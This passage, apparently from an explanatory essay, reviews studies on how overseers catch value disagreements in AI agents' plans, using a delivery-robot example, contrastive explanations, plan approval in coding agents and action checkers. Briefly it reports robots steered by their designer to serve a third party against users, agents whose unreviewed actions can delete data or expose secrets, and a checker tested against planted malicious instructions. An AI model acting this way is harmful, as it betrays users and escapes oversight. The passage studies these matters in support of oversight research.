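3. State what that plan would improve, what it would make worse, and that the agent judged the exchange not worth it.
4. Repeat this for every other attribute. If no plan does better on an attribute, say so.

For attribute $i$ and target $\theta_i$, the second step solves

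$$\min_{\pi'}\ \sum_{j\neq i} w_j x_j(\pi')+w'_i x_i(\pi')\quad\text{such that}\quad x_i(\pi')\le\theta_i$$

where $w'_i$ is a small positive weight. It settles ties in favour of plans that use less of attribute $i$, so the result is always Pareto-optimal.

For route A, the explanation would read roughly as follows:

> Route A takes 10 minutes, which is the shortest possible time, and goes through 3 private rooms. I could go through 2 fewer rooms by taking route B instead. However, this would take 4 minutes longer. I decided not to do that because sparing 2 rooms is not worth 4 minutes.

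The last sentence shows the overseer that the robot would spend less than 2 minutes to avoid a room. To see whether she disagrees, she only has to decide whether she would spend 4 minutes to keep the robot out of two rooms. She doesn't need to know that her own limit is 5 minutes per room.

The choice of target affects whether the overseer notices the disagreement. If the robot had looked for a route with no private rooms, it would have found C and reported that sparing 3 rooms was not worth 10 extra minutes. An overseer who values a room at 3 minutes would agree, since she counts A as 19 minutes and C as 20. She would then approve A without learning about B, which she would count as only 17. Sukkerd and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that a target close to the proposed plan may produce a nearly identical alternative. They let the planner miss a demanding target at a penalty, but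 leave the choice of target to whoever builds the system.

The explanation can only compare attributes that the planner measures. If nobody had told the robot about private rooms, it would report that its route was the fastest and mention no trade-off.

### What the explanation changed

Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations in their experiment with the package-delivery robot. They recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and excluded seven who gave unreasonable answers to check questions. Each of the remaining 99 received one of 16 cost profiles, worked out what the robot's route cost under it, and judged in three scenarios whether that route was the best available. All 99 saw the route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 also saw contrastive explanations with one to three alternatives.

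The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). When the robot had planned with the wrong weights, the odds were 0.36 times as high as when its weights matched the profile. Odds are not probabilities, so these figures don't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often. The table gives the fitted model's probabilities of a correct answer for a typical participant and a question of average difficulty.

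| What participants saw | Robot used the participant's weights | Robot used different weights |
|---|---|---|
| The route and its figures | 68% | 44% |
| The same, with the explanation | 89% | 75% |

Without an explanation, people missed the disagreement more often than they noticed it. They were also just as confident when the robot had the wrong weights as when it had the right ones, so doubt didn't prompt them to look again. The explanations raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

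Participants without explanations had to find other routes on the map themselves, while the others were given some. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the explanation's wording from the effect of seeing the alternatives, and a plain list of routes might have worked as well.

It also didn't test whether people know their own preferences. Every participant had a dollar price for each concern, could use a calculator, and had passed a test on applying such prices. An overseer who has never put a price on a private room can't calculate a total, which could make the disagreement harder to spot. But she may find it easier to choose between two concrete routes than to apply somebody else's price list.

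### Asking for a different plan

If the overseer already has an alternative in mind, she can ask about it. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected the questions that 15 people asked about plans in three scenarios. Of 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common type, with 75 questions, was about why the plan included a certain action.

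Krarup and colleagues sorted the 151 questions into seven types, all about which actions the plan contains or when they happen, and none about weights. An overseer who objects to route A is therefore more likely to ask why the robot goes through the records office than why it counts a room as one minute, so the agent has to work out that her question may be about costs.

Krarup and colleagues' system answers a user's question about a plan by turning the question into a constraint, adding it to the planning problem, and running the same planner again. The user compares the two plans and can add further constraints until she is satisfied. Krarup and colleagues assume that the planner's goal and its description of what each action does match the user's, but that its constraints, preferences or formula for scoring a plan differ from hers. She may conclude that her own plan is better than any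 the planner found.

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how such an answer can go wrong. Two warehouse robots must move two pallets, and the best plan takes about 20.0 units of time. One robot, Tom, drives away from a shelf where a pallet is waiting, so the user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. The planner makes Tom pick it up and finds a plan that takes 23.5 units. But in the new plan Tom puts the pallet straight back down, and the other robot fetches it later. The extra 3.5 units come from a pointless action, and the user still doesn't know what would happen if Tom delivered the pallet. She can ask a narrower question, or the planner can keep searching, but Cashmore and colleagues don't know how to guarantee that the requested action serves a purpose.

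Comparing total costs has a more basic flaw when the disagreement is about weights. If the agent's plan is optimal under the stated costs, no alternative can have a lower total, so the comparison always favours the agent's plan. Suppose the overseer asks why the robot's route, A, goes through private rooms. The robot replans without them and reports that route C costs 20 and A costs 13, so A seems better. If the robot lists the attributes separately, she learns that C takes 10 more minutes and goes through 3 fewer private rooms. She might find C too slow and ask for a route through at most one room, and the robot would then find B.

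The overseer gets the plan she wants for this delivery by accepting B, but the robot still counts a room as one minute, so she would have to ask again on the next delivery. Krarup and colleagues state that their process reconciles the two sides only for the current problem.

Rebecca Eifler, Jörg Hoffmann and their colleagues describe plans by properties that a plan either has or lacks, instead of using totals. Their method works out which properties cannot occur together in any plan. If the user asks why the plan lacks some property, the method lists what she would have to give up to get it. In the office, the agent cannot arrive within 15 minutes without going through a private room, but it can do so by going through only one. An overseer who reads this knows that a route like B exists, even if nobody has drawn it for her.

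The result depends on the cut-offs. If the time limit were 13 minutes, the summary would correctly state that a fast delivery rules out a route through only one room. But B misses that limit by just one minute, which the overseer might be happy to wait.

### When the explanation reveals somebody else's goal

A plan can also serve a third party. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) studied robots whose designer had steered them into recommending routes past advertisements, for example by narrowing a passage with boxes or starting the robot facing away from the other route. Participants chose a route for each robot and then watched a video of the trip. Each advertisement made the video three or four seconds longer, and participants received a fixed payment, so a route without advertisements saved them time. The robots minimised their own steps and gave no weight to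 the participants' time.

The 120 participants formed three equal groups. One group received no explanation. Another learned why the robot recommended its route, for instance that the robot was too wide for a gap. The third also learned that the designer wanted the robot to pass the advertisements, and how the designer had made it do so.

Participants who knew the designer's goal as well as the robot's reasons chose the advertisement-free route less often than those who knew only the robot's reasons, which is the opposite of what we might expect. When there were two routes, 18.3% of those who knew both chose it, compared with 55.8% of those who knew only the reasons. When there was also a route that the robot couldn't complete, the figures were 9.2% and 35%. Participants who knew the designer's goal also trusted the designer and the robot more than those who had received no explanation.

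The participants understood the situation and often described the designer's aim correctly in their written comments, but some took it as part of their instructions. One wrote that anyone who avoided the advertisements "might be failing the brief", and another didn't know whether to avoid them or watch them. Caglar and colleagues conclude that many tried to help the designer, and that losing a few seconds was not enough to make them resist. If so, some participants who chose the "wrong" route may have been acting on a reasonable preference.

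The study still shows that people can notice a conflict of interest without acting on it. If a booking agent tells a traveller that its operator earns more from a certain hotel, it should probably also tell her that she is free to choose another.

### Editing a plan before it runs

The people in these studies could only judge or choose plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) let some people change them. An assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and carried it out in a simulation. The 248 participants fell into four groups, by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each action during the simulation.

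The researchers chose three tasks where the assistant's plan was flawed and three where it was correct. They rated each plan from 1 to 5 and asked each participant whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Trust counted as *calibrated* if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower. The ranges in the table cover the different groups.

| Task | Rating of the assistant's plan | Average rating when people could edit it | Participants with calibrated trust |
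|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–27% |
| Pay a credit-card bill | 3 | 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 80–97% |
| Book flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 82–90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 75–85% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them. Editing improved this plan: nobody who had to use it unchanged got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But editing made all three correct plans worse on average. In the alarm task, the assistant succeeded 89% to 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% to 82% of the time when people could edit it.

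Participants trusted most plans, good or bad. Across the six tasks, their trust was calibrated about half the time in every group, so people who could edit a plan were no better at judging it. Taking part in the planning also made the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

The measure is somewhat harsh on the participants. It was reasonable to trust the unedited credit-card plan, since the assistant completed the task correctly with it at least 72% of the time, but the researchers counted that trust as mistaken. This reasoning doesn't apply to the currency plan, which always failed.

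Checking each action during execution helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could step in, the success rate rose from 3–6% to about 22%. Approving a good plan doesn't guarantee that the assistant will make good choices where the plan leaves them open.

Much stronger models have replaced GPT-3.5-turbo, so these success rates are weak evidence about current agents. People's tendency to believe a plausible plan may have changed less. The study's plans also had flaws that a careful reader could find by comparing the plan with the task. A plan that follows route A has no missing step or wrong detail, so the overseer could check every line and find nothing to correct.

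### Plan approval in everyday use

Several widely used coding agents now have a *plan mode*, in which the agent writes a plan and waits for approval before it changes anything. At Microsoft, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built one for spreadsheets, described in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026). Microsoft has since released a version in Excel. The agent asks clarifying questions and then writes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The user can edit or reorder the steps, or run only the first few and look at the result.

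In the researchers' experiment, 24 people worked both with plan mode and with an agent that started immediately. With plan mode, they spent less effort refining the result afterwards, because they had already answered questions about what they wanted. They also rated the tool more highly, but the finished workbooks did not differ notably. We can't tell from these results whether anyone rejected a plan over its costs.

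A plan can also lack the information an overseer would need to reject it over its costs. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose plans have seven sections: the goal, context, files to change, files to create, steps, how to verify the result, and risks. The user can approve the plan or ask for a revision. No section is set aside for an alternative plan or for what the chosen one gives up. A developer who cares more about easy maintenance than a quick fix would have to think of the slower solution herself.

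Experienced developers sometimes notice the disagreement when they review a plan. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described working out plans with an agent because it was less work than repairing code later, especially when a problem had several possible solutions and they wanted a particular one. They also said that agents miss requirements that seem obvious to people, such as security and maintainability. One warned that "if you provide a high level plan, you get high level code". A short plan is easier to read, but it may leave out the steps where the costs arise.

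It isn't yet clear whether written plans improve the resulting software. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls this the most pressing open question in its area and suggests comparing how often developers undo changes made with and without a plan file.

Approval also helps only if people look at what they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. These actions, such as running commands and reading files, can delete data or expose secrets without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't.

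Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more requests, and the survey can't separate the two, so that last result doesn't show that knowing the risks makes people careless. The developers were also describing their own habits, and the researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample. Most developers said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervision mentally demanding. When the researchers asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

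### Automatic checks on single actions

A second program could review actions when people don't. Ning, Jones and colleagues (*When Actions Go Off-Task*, 2026) built one that reviews each action before an agent carries it out on a computer screen. A quick check lets through actions that clearly belong to the task. For the others, a language model checks the screen for malicious instructions, predicts what the action would do, and assesses whether it fits the user's request. If the action doesn't fit, the program sends the agent the reason and prompts it for a different action.

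The researchers tested it on 2,264 actions that people had labelled, of which 1,000 were misaligned. The best version caught 77% of the misaligned actions, and 90% of the actions it flagged were misaligned. In a separate test with planted malicious instructions, it reduced the attackers' success rate by more than 90%.

Ning and colleagues call an action *aligned* if it meets three conditions:

- The agent takes it to carry out the user's instruction, not somebody else's.
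- It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
- It plausibly contributes to the user's task.

They add that an aligned action may be inefficient. This makes sense for their purpose, because a program that blocked every inefficient action would constantly interrupt the agent. But it means an agent can waste a lot of the overseer's time without taking any misaligned action.

Route A would probably pass too. Each step takes the parcel closer to its destination, and nobody has forbidden the robot to enter a private room. A checker that knew the overseer minded the disturbance could in principle reject the route under the condition about undesired consequences. But she accepts one such room on route B, so entering a room can't be wrong in itself. She objects to going through three rooms to save four minutes, and a checker can discover that only by comparing whole routes.

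### Corrections that become rules

When the overseer does spot a disagreement, the agent could use her correction in later plans. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for people who organise seminars by email. The agent proposes a plan, shows which rules led to it, and drafts the messages. It turns the user's edits and answers into lasting rules, email templates and *stop hooks* (situations where the agent must pause).

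Some of these rules settle a trade-off without assigning a value to either side. Under one rule, the agent gives up on a speaker after three unanswered emails, which sets how much pestering an extra chance to fill a slot justifies. The organiser may never have thought about it that way, but she can read the rule and change the number.

Ten people used the system on two consecutive days with simulated speakers. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8, and with letting it send emails without approval from about 3 to 4.3. Comfort hardly changed for emails that asked a speaker to clarify something, and one participant explained that existing rules usually don't cover these. Two organisers later used the system for three real events, keeping the final say over every message. One of them said that real life was "super complex" and that new situations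 required further changes to the rules.

These results mostly measure how comfortable people felt, not whether the agent made the choices they would have made. Comfort could rise because the agent had learned their preferences or because they had stopped checking. One participant planned to spend less time reading replies on the second day, and another said the warnings let her skim everything else. Skimming is safe only if the warnings appear when they should. In a separate test with 100 prepared messages, the system correctly decided 93% of the time whether a message needed the user's attention.

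Turning a correction into a rule can also apply it too broadly. In an example in the paper, a professor asks to speak by video, the organiser agrees, and the system records that speakers may appear by video if they ask. The organiser might have made the exception only because this speaker was hard to get. Similarly, an overseer who rejects route A once may be doing so only to protect a particular meeting.

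*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) illustrates this problem with a traveller flying from New York. She prefers the nearer airport, LaGuardia, but tells her agent that "JFK is fine if it saves at least $100". This gives the agent a switching point. If the agent saves it and she keeps accepting the results, it may become a fixed rule, even for trips when she is in a hurry and a short drive matters more. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent ask whether to keep the figure for future trips, or say that it applies only to this booking.

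The example belongs to a list of five things that people and agents have to settle as they work together:

- **Specification:** what the person wants
- **Process:** when the agent should act, ask or pause
- **Evaluation:** how to judge the result
- **Adaptation:** what the agent should carry over to later tasks
- **Recalibration:** how people adjust their trust and habits to what the agent can do

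*SPEAR* is a position paper and reports no experiment, but its advice on evaluation fits the delivery robot well. A traveller who receives only a flight confirmation learns just that the agent has finished, but if the message also gives the price and states that the flight lands 30 minutes after her deadline, she can see what trade-off the agent made.

### What an approval screen would have to show

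For the delivery, a screen that exposes the disagreement could be quite small:

| Route | Minutes | Private rooms | Best choice if sparing a room is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (proposed) | 10 | 3 | less than 2 minutes |
| B | 14 | 1 | 2 to 6 minutes |
| C | 20 | 0 | more than 6 minutes |

Below the table, the robot would state that it counted a room as 1 minute because the overseer entered that figure. If the figure came from the manufacturer or an office rule, the robot should say so, since the overseer may have more reason to question a default than a number she chose with care.

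The middle columns give the amount of each attribute instead of a total. They should include attributes to which the robot gives no weight, as long as it can measure them. For example, a robot that ignores private rooms when it plans can still count them if it has a map. With the amounts listed, the overseer also doesn't have to guess how a plan will turn out, which people do badly when they see only its steps.

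The last column gives the switching points. None of the experiments above tested whether people understand such figures, and the figures wouldn't fit in one column if there were many attributes. The evidence for naming alternatives is better, because Sukkerd and colleagues' participants judged plans much more accurately when they saw alternatives. If the screen has room for only one addition, it should be the alternative the overseer is most likely to prefer.

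The overseer should be able to choose B by name, because that gives the robot more information than a bare rejection, which human operators in the Ask2Decide benchmark often gave. A separate question, "Only this time, or from now on?", would keep the robot from treating one hurried choice as a rule.

An agent that runs on a language model may have no explicit weight to display, and what it says about its priorities can be unreliable, as the shopping agents showed. The screen should therefore use figures for the chosen item and the alternatives that come directly from the shop or booking site.

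Showing the overseer a full comparison before every delivery would soon tire her. The robot can skip it when no plausible weighting of the costs would change the best route. When it does show the comparison, it should also draw the routes on a map, where she may recognise a cost that the comparison doesn't list.
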